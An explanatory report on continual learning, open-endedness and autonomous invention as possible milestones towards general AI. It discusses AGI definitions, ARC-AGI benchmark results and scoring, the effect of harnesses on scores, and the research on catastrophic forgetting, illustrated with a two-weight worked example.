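# Continual learning, open-endedness and autonomous invention as milestones towards general AI

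## What are the three capabilities, and why are they called milestones?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive ability. Because people disagree about the exact definition, researchers for years measured progress with tests that seemed to need general intelligence. As of late 2026, the best systems score near the top of many of those tests, and some researchers and test designers now point to further abilities as the next evidence to look for. This report covers three of them. Continual learning is gaining lasting knowledge and skill from a stream of experience without losing earlier skills. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. Autonomous invention is creating a new and worthwhile concept, method or artefact when people supplied neither the goal nor the central idea. People disagree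 about whether current systems still lack these abilities.

### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. During training, software feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the network predicts that text well. Further rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks. Once the developer releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed. Yarrow writes in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that after release the model "stops learning, permanently". To add to what the model knows, the developer trains it further and releases a new version.

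A released model can still use new information while it works. Its context window, the text it can read at once, serves as short-term memory. If a user pastes a contract into the window, the model can answer questions about it, but the contract leaves no trace in the model's weights after the session closes. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its notes and controls what it sees next. It can save notes to a file and put them back into the context window in a later session, which partly provides a longer-term memory. The choice of harness can greatly change a model's results. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's Astra model scored at best 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with a plain harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning.

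Many of the tests that make headlines are static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of separate questions with known answers. Learning from one question should not help a system with the next. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Other tests are far from saturated (the same model scores 41.4% on AutomationBench), but the trend is clearly towards saturation.

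Static benchmarks also leave some abilities untested, however hard their questions are. The model starts each question fresh, so the score cannot show whether it would have improved with experience. The list of questions ends, so the test cannot show whether the model would eventually have stopped producing anything new. And people wrote the questions, so the model never had to decide what was worth asking. The main reason for interest in continual learning, open-endedness and autonomous invention is that a system could get full marks on every static benchmark without showing whether it has any of the three.

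### What people mean by AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this standard, a system that does the work better than people qualifies whether or not anything inside it resembles human thinking. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, instead means a system with human-level cognition, including the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects to see one within two to three years.

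A system could meet either of these definitions without meeting the other. It might outperform people at most paid work while lacking some faculty that few jobs require. Or it might have every human faculty at the level of an ordinary adult, which would meet Hassabis's definition, and still perform worse than professionals in most occupations. Some people use the term more loosely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because he separates how general a system is from how good it is. By that distinction, an early language model was general even though it was barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Musser reports this argument in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* and concludes that the word's meaning has drifted.

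It slipped further on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters that day with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that the company did not officially call the model AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI an "almost blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He recalled that OpenAI had at first expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

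Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI. Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. In March, Huang had offered a criterion for AGI, the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post did not mention it, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

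The AGI Society reviewed both statements a week later and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It also found that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have tried to supply one, consisting of ten very different tasks, of which a system should complete at least eight. Roytburg lists some of them as things a well-educated adult can do, such as mastering a new video game within hours and laughing at the right moments in a film. Roytburg also includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which most well-educated adults could not do.

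### The three abilities in ordinary life

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning on the job without forgetting earlier skills. A new employee in an accounts department is competent but slow on her first day. By month six, she knows which supplier always invoices twice, which manager wants a phone call instead of an email, and why nobody trusts the March spreadsheet, and she still knows how to do double-entry bookkeeping. Continual learning is valuable because her training could not have included this knowledge, which is specific to one office.

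A language model with fixed weights starts each session with only what it learned in training and whatever notes its harness has kept. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that this might be what still separates language models from AGI. Brockman thought the mechanism was a detail. He argued that if a system learns from its user and adapts, it should not matter whether the memory is in the weights or in a scratchpad, and that scratchpads had gone further than seemed reasonable. But scratchpads might have a limit, since reading someone's notes on how to ride a bicycle isn't enough to be able to ride one. Only evidence about how much a system can learn through notes can settle the question.

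Open-endedness is easier to see in a scientific culture than in a person. Someone builds a microscope and finds living things in pond water. Researchers study what these organisms do and learn that some of them cause disease. They develop drugs that kill them, but the survivors become resistant, and resistance becomes a field that nobody could have described when the first microscope was built. Each discovery makes new questions possible. A process that only recombined a fixed stock of ideas would not be open-ended, because it would slow down and stop. Neither would one that produced random symbols, because it would never stop but nobody could learn anything from its output.

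Autonomous invention means choosing a problem as well as solving it. One example is whoever first saw travellers dragging heavy suitcases through a station and thought of adding wheels. Luggage makers had not asked for this, so the inventor had to choose the problem, which was arguably harder than solving it. An engineer whose employer asks for a more comfortable handle may do brilliant work, but it isn't autonomous invention in this sense because the employer chose the problem.

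The abilities often travel together in people, which makes it tempting to treat them as a package. They are separable:

- An AI bookkeeper could improve every month at one firm's accounts, level off once it had mastered them, and never do anything its manager had not requested. It would have continual learning alone.
- Biological evolution has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years. It has no inventor with a goal, and a great many of its products learn very little in their lifetimes.
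- A model with frozen weights might, in a single session, notice an important problem nobody had raised and solve it, then have no further ideas of any value. That would count as autonomous invention, with no lasting learning and no open-endedness.

The distinction matters when interpreting news from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as the AGI Society recounts, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. If the proof is right, it is an extraordinary feat of problem-solving. But mathematicians had posed the problem long before, so the proof does not by itself show that an AI can also find such a problem. The proof may well contain new concepts, and how much credit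 those deserve is a separate question.

### Who says what is missing

Hassabis has published more lists of missing abilities than any other leader in the field, and his lists change. In one interview with the newsletter Big Technology, he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. At Davos in January 2026, he told Big Technology that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, or better long-term reasoning and planning. In New Delhi a month later, he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency across tasks, according to Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*. According to the website Stellar Moments' summary of a Bloomberg interview, he put scientific creativity at the top, meaning the ability to generate hypotheses rather than settle other people's conjectures, and said that finding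 the right question is often much harder than finding the answer.

That last item is close to autonomous invention. Continual learning is on all of these lists except the one that includes long-term memory. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post that collects his remarks, suggests that he sometimes uses the two terms interchangeably. None of the lists includes open-endedness by name.

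Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), also emphasises continual learning, and has long argued that an intelligent system should keep learning from its own experience for as long as it runs. Sakana AI (2026), a research company in Japan, compares machines with animals and lists more capabilities. When it announced its Frontier Intelligence Group in September to look for alternatives to today's methods, the company wrote that biological intelligence learns continuously, needs far less data to generalise, and can explore through "self-directed, open-ended curiosity". It added that current systems falter badly in genuinely novel situations. Sakana has a business reason to think the present approach is incomplete, and Nvidia has a business reason to think that approach has succeeded.

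ARC Prize, which makes tests for AI, is working out how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation" now that AI has beaten its puzzle games. Recursive self-improvement means AI improving the methods or systems that produce the next AI. According to Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop regards invention as the major remaining gap and says the next version of the benchmark will focus on it. Similarly, Ben Goertzel, who helped make AGI a research field, told Musser that in his own use Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

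There is no agreed list of milestones, and none of these people names exactly continual learning, open-endedness and autonomous invention. Continual learning has the widest support. Open-endedness and invention are often combined, in phrases like "open-ended innovation", and the people who care most about them are mostly not the ones who talk most about memory.

Other capabilities are also serious candidates for milestones. Yarrow lists six unsolved problems, including continual learning. Another is hierarchical planning, the ability to handle tasks nested inside tasks. Making a sandwich, for example, includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Learning from video is hard because a pixel, unlike a word, means almost nothing alone. Data efficiency is how few examples a system needs, and generalisation is how well it copes with cases unlike those examples. Reliability, the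 difference between being right 90% of the time and 99.999% of the time, is most of what matters for a self-driving car.

Yarrow's verdict that language models had made no progress on any of the six now looks wrong. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, which is hard to reconcile with zero progress on generalisation or on learning from little experience. The complaint that models are unreliable has held up better. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked a recent model, GPT-5.6, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It managed, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours". Reliability may matter more for the economy than anything else on these lists, but it is easier to measure than the three abilities because a tester can learn a lot by running ordinary questions many times and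 counting the failures.

### Milestones and definitions

A milestone is evidence of progress towards AGI, not a definition of it. Confusing the two causes much of the trouble. A child's first sentence, for example, is a milestone on the way to adulthood, but it doesn't define adulthood.

ARC Prize distinguishes milestones from AGI itself, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When it launched its puzzle games, it warned that beating them would not prove that a system is AGI. When Astra beat them, ARC Prize celebrated the result as a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. It pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

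How much the three abilities matter depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter requires none of them. Under its definition, a model with frozen weights and excellent notes would be AGI if it outperformed people at most valuable work. The three abilities would still be evidence of AGI, since many jobs reward knowledge that workers can only acquire while doing them. Hassabis's definition does require continual learning, because people learn all their lives and a system that couldn't would lack a basic human ability.

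Invention and open-endedness fit less well as milestones towards human-level AI. Humanity as a whole invents a great deal, but most people never invent anything of note. Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system given only the knowledge of 1911 could derive general relativity, a test that almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed. Open-endedness is even less a trait of individuals, since it appears in sciences and cultures over generations. A system might match a typical adult without either capability, and one with both would probably exceed human level.

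## Why did high scores on existing tests stop settling the question?

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence. Developers who know in advance what a test contains can write rules for it by hand, or train a system on millions of similar cases. The score then mostly reflects the developers' money and cleverness, and may not predict how the system would cope with a task they had not foreseen.

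Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two people pass the same Portuguese exam, one after four years in Lisbon and the other after six weeks with a textbook, they are equally skilled, but the second looks like the better learner. Her six weeks would be less impressive if she already spoke Spanish, though, and if the exam repeated exercises from her textbook, she may have memorised the answers.

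Chollet's definition covers all of this. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, it treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the learner knows about the task before starting, such as Spanish. Experience is the relevant new information the learner receives along the way, such as six weeks of exercises. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from what the learner practised. Chollet also gave a formula. Without its weights and averages, each task contributes:

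generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system does well on this measure if it starts with little prior knowledge and handles tasks far beyond what it practised. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because Chollet defined the quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find such lengths. For a language model trained on much of the internet, nobody could even roughly list the priors. A practical test therefore has to control the priors through its design.

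### Puzzles made of coloured grids

Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the argument. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, ideas people have from birth or very early childhood, such as that objects persist and that some things are inside others. They contain no words or cultural symbols. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help, and three or four examples are too few to train a network on in the usual way.

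This worked for years. ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, even as they improved at nearly everything else. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had, but noted that OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public puzzles.

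ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules. A solver might have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with an average of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. It was meant to test how well reasoning models cope as the reasoning gets more complex. In that year's competition, which limited entrants to cheap hardware, the best system scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

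ARC Prize suspects that some of this skill came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A computer can check answers to these puzzles, so a developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, discard the wrong answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most puzzles on the real test would resemble ones the model had seen. ARC Prize also found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own colour code in its reasoning, writing that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The prompt had presented the grids as arrays of digits without saying which digit stood for which colour. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC puzzles, but much weaker evidence that the model could not have solved the new ones without that training.

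### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include pressing any of five keys, undoing a move and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The prompt for AI players includes the lines "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but no explanation of what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning.

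One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to discover which shape it controls, that walls stop it, that the guards are dangerous and where it needs to go. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones with new mechanics, so a player who doesn't understand the first few levels will get stuck. ARC Prize wanted the games to test exploring, building a model of how the world works, finding the goal, and planning a way to reach it.

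The designers tried to keep developers from again getting high scores through heavy training. They published only 25 of the 135 games and kept the other 110 private. They rejected any level that a player pressing keys at random would win more than once in 10,000 tries. They also compared each new game with the old ones, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both at half the length of two separate programs.

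The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because each action is a piece of experience with the game. If a typical person completes a level in *h* actions and the AI completes it in *a* actions, then:

level score = min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)²

Suppose people need 24 actions for the fourth level of a five-level game, and the AI needs 30. Then *h* ÷ *a* is 0.8, and the level score is 0.8², or 0.64. Later levels count for more. The five levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15, so this level adds 0.64 × 4/15, or about 17 percentage points, to the score for the game. A player that finishes only the first four levels can't score above 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficient it is. The final score is the average over all games.

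The squaring punishes waste severely. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice it gets nothing, because ARC Prize stops a run that has used five times the human number. The 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from inflating the total. (There is a small inconsistency here. The paper's formula squares the 1.15, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation give the maximum as 115%.)

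The human baseline, *h*, changed after launch. It was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best human player on that level. ARC Prize switched to the median player on 14 April and raised the cap from 1.0 to 1.15 the same day, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The median includes only people who completed the level, and if their number is even, it is the action count of the slower of the two middle players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline depended partly on luck, since in at least one game an early choice could rule out the best score no matter how well someone played afterwards. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point at the time. They probably raise a strong player's score by more, but they can't explain what happened later in the year.

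### What "humans score 100%" means

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presented such scores alongside the claim that "Humans score 100%". *momom2's shortform* criticized the contrast as "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted.

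The critic has a point about the human baseline. ARC Prize included a game if at least two of about ten people finished it, and then measured AI against people who had succeeded. The 100% human score means that some people could finish each game, not that a typical person would. In ARC Prize's own data for the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. Everyone who tried r11l finished it, while only 2 of 14 people finished bp35. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes the same complaint about ARC Prize's 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2.

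But the AI models did play these games badly, and a score of 0.5% is poor under any choice of human baseline. The public games have six to ten levels, and the first, a tutorial, is worth about 2% to 5% of a game's score. A model that matched people on the tutorial of every game and then got stuck would have beaten every AI score at launch.

The gap closed within six months. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with a better one. With the better harness, it beat the human baseline on nearly every level, using 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient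 even after machines could finish the games.

By December, models from three companies had scored above 97%. The table gives results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. These results come from ARC Prize and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the competition results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
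|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The competition is for open-source systems, which have to run without internet access and so can't call on any of these models. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but that track's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

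*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which used an open-source language model compressed to run on a single graphics card. The system tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files it could reread. It did not train any weights on the test games. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses different games from the final ranking. Unlike a general-purpose model, though, it was designed for this test.

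### Did the score belong to the harness?

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model sees the game, writes a reply, and can carry forward any notes it includes in that reply. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record grows too long, replaces it with a summary.

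Before Astra came out, OpenAI had argued for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in which Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and a few notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning kept and summaries switched on, the same model went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text.

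OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general-purpose settings were acceptable if developers had not made them for the benchmark and all customers could use them. This was a change from ARC Prize's position at launch, when it said it would not use a harness for official scores because a future AGI would not need one.

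*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) took the opposite view when Astra's results appeared. The best evidence for this view is one row in ARC Prize's results, where Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin also pointed out that the most widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used a different harness for each model.

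That comparison was unfair, but the headline claim doesn't follow. Changing one at a time shows that the model and the harness both made a large difference. On the same set of games with the Standard harness, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the harness can't explain any of that gain. Switching Astra to the Provider Adapter then raised its score to 99.9%. Similar memory features got the older model only to 38.3%, though that was on the public games, so the comparison is rough.

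The row with no reasoning effort is less damning than it looks, because a model set to "none" can still work things out in its visible replies. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). One possible explanation is that this harness keeps what a model writes openly but discards its private reasoning, so at low effort Astra lost useful ideas that it would otherwise have written in its replies. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is right, the adapter helped mainly by keeping the model's earlier thinking available, which can matter more than extra thinking.

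ARC Prize gave its human testers no scratch pad, so the common defence of the higher score, that people use notes too, doesn't apply here. A better defence is that the Provider Adapter gives the model the kind of memory people already have. A person who decides on move 12 that the blue square is a key still knows it on move 13 without writing it down. The 99.9% therefore seems the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is still useful because it tests whether a model can identify the information it will need later.

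Other harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% with this one. The result is self-reported, and the team reran low-scoring games and kept the better attempt. Still, the improvement is very large, and much of it came from a human idea about how to play.

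ARC Prize has evidence that such ideas can fail to transfer. In tests before launch, a Duke University harness built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Constantin's objection would be fair against a harness like that, but it doesn't fit well against one that OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products.

### What a perfect score leaves open

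Chollet's measure divides by priors plus experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only one part of that sum, the actions a player takes inside the game. It doesn't count the thinking between actions or anything before the game began. A developer could therefore train a model on thousands of imitation games so that it needs fewer actions, without making it a more efficient learner overall. Keeping games secret makes this harder, but developers have had 25 public examples to imitate, and ARC Prize believes that mass-produced imitations helped models beat the two earlier tests. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra, though nobody outside the company can easily rule it out.

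People also remain far cheaper by one measure, the cost per game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize acknowledged when Astra beat the games that they are tightly bounded and deterministic, with closed-ended goals. Deterministic means that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a rule that a player has discovered keeps working. In an office, the same email can please a client in May and annoy her in June. Closed-ended means that each game has a set end point. The player has to discover the goal, but a designer chose it, so even a perfect player has not shown that it can decide what is worth doing. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is designing the next version, ARC-AGI-4, around invention, with tasks that call for genuinely new ideas.

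The games do require learning from experience, but only briefly. People who finished one typically took about eight minutes. A player has to carry what it learned on level 2 into level 5, but the next game has different rules. A system could forget everything about each game before starting the next and still score 100%.

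## Why do neural networks struggle to keep learning?

Developers could keep updating a model's weights while people use it, but they normally stop training before release. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) explains that if a developer simply continues training on new data, that data usually has too much effect or too little. To add a lot of new data, developers have usually discarded the old network and trained another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars each time.

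Researchers don't fully understand why continued training goes wrong, but they have identified two problems. Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of old skills when a network learns something new. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the network's ability to learn new things.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections. The software shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. These corrections don't account for earlier examples unless the software shows them to the network again.

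A tiny model is enough to see the consequences. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and predicts

w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

Both weights start at 0. Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. The model predicts 0, which is too low. Both weights affect the prediction equally, so gradient descent raises them equally until they reach (1, 1), where the prediction is 2.

Task B also has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 0. The model now predicts 1. Because x2 is 0, w2 doesn't affect the prediction, so training lowers only w1, and the weights end up at (0, 1). The model then gets B right, but its prediction for A has fallen from 2 to 1.

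The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks, so forgetting need not come from a lack of capacity. Here it happened because training on B alone did not push w2 up.

### Replay

The most direct remedy is to keep training the network on old examples. Suppose the weights are (0, 1) and the network trains on A again. Its prediction is 1 too low, so training adds 0.5 to each weight, giving (0.5, 1.5). Training on B again then returns w1 to 0, which leaves (0, 1.5) and a prediction of 1.5 for A. Another round takes the weights to (0, 1.75). Each round halves the error on A, and the weights approach (0, 2).

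Replay works, but developers have to store the old data and pay to train on it again. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the amount of stored data would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Replay is more complicated for language models because they go through several rounds of training on different kinds of data, and a developer would need to preserve the effects of each. To avoid the storage problem, *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes having the model generate its own replay data before it learns anything new. This presumably works only for things the model can still reproduce well.

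### Penalising changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, a DeepMind team that included Demis Hassabis, wanted a method that didn't need the old data. They called it elastic weight consolidation. After the network learns task A, the software estimates how much each weight matters to A. While the network learns B, it minimises

loss on B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and Fᵢ is its importance to A, calculated from how sensitive the network's outputs are to that weight. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The effect is like attaching each weight to its old value with a spring, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most for A.

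This doesn't work well on the two-weight model. A depends equally on both weights, so both springs are equally stiff, with F = 1. B doesn't depend on w2, so w2 stays at 1. The weight w1 settles between 0, which is best for B, and 1, where the spring pulls it. If the loss on B is half the squared error, w1 ends up at λ/(1 + λ).

| λ | Final weights | Prediction for B (target 0) | Prediction for A (target 2) |
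|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The two errors always add up to 1, so a stiffer spring reduces one only by increasing the other. This happens because the penalty treats each weight separately. Task A only needs w1 and w2 to add up to 2, so w1 can move away from 1 if w2 makes up the difference. A penalty that also covered pairs of weights would reflect this and lead to (0, 2). But for a network with a billion weights, a table of all the pairs would have roughly a billion billion entries, so the usual method keeps only the diagonal, with one number per weight.

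The example makes the method look a little worse than it is, since a real network has many weights that hardly matter to any given task and can change freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each new task. Ordinary training quickly ruined performance on earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the old task but left the network unable to learn the new one properly. When the penalty was larger for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks, the network learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. The team also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, giving at most one point per game, for playing at human level. Agents with ordinary training never scored above one point in total, while agents with the penalty learned to play several games.

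*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also found much less forgetting, with the trade-off of slightly worse learning on new tasks.

### Separate and sparse weights

A third option is to give each task its own weights. In the example, a second pair of weights at (0, 0) would produce the correct answers for B, and the first pair could stay at (1, 1) for A. The software would then have to select the right pair for each input, and nothing the model learned from A could help it with B.

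In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a language model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model looks up only a few slots for each piece of text. When it learns a new fact, the software changes only the slots that the model uses heavily for that fact but seldom for ordinary text. Changing slots that it often uses for ordinary text could damage abilities like grammar, which every later answer depends on.

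In one experiment, researchers taught models of 1.3 billion parameters a thousand trivia facts, one after another, and then tested them on unrelated factual questions. Ordinary training of all the weights cut the score on those questions by 89%. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals alone, cut it by 71%. Updating 500 memory slots at a time cut it by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. LoRA's result shows that leaving the original weights alone isn't enough to prevent forgetting, because the added weights affect the model's output on every input, including those unrelated to the new facts.

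*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memories to models after their main training. It also reports fast learning with little forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged the models' reasoning on maths problems. These results are promising for facts but are weaker evidence about skills, such as negotiating or debugging, which probably don't fit as neatly into a few memory slots.

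### How much do language models forget in practice?

Language models forget less than those numbers suggest, at least when developers do the training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after almost 30 real training stages, such as turning a general model into a coding model. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage and incorrectly afterwards, because gains elsewhere can hide such losses in an average. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Bigger models tended to forget less.

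A model may still have some of the knowledge it seems to have forgotten. For example, when asked who was president of the United States, one kind of coding model gave a response and then continued into computer code, which made it hard to tell which part was the answer.

Andrew Lampinen's blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that severe forgetting can't be universal, since developers train language models in several very different stages, and this would fail if each stage wiped out the last. That seems right, but these stages use large, varied and carefully chosen datasets. A model that learns from its users might have to learn one person's preferences from a single message. Lin and colleagues' stream of single facts is closer to that situation, and it is where ordinary training did worst.

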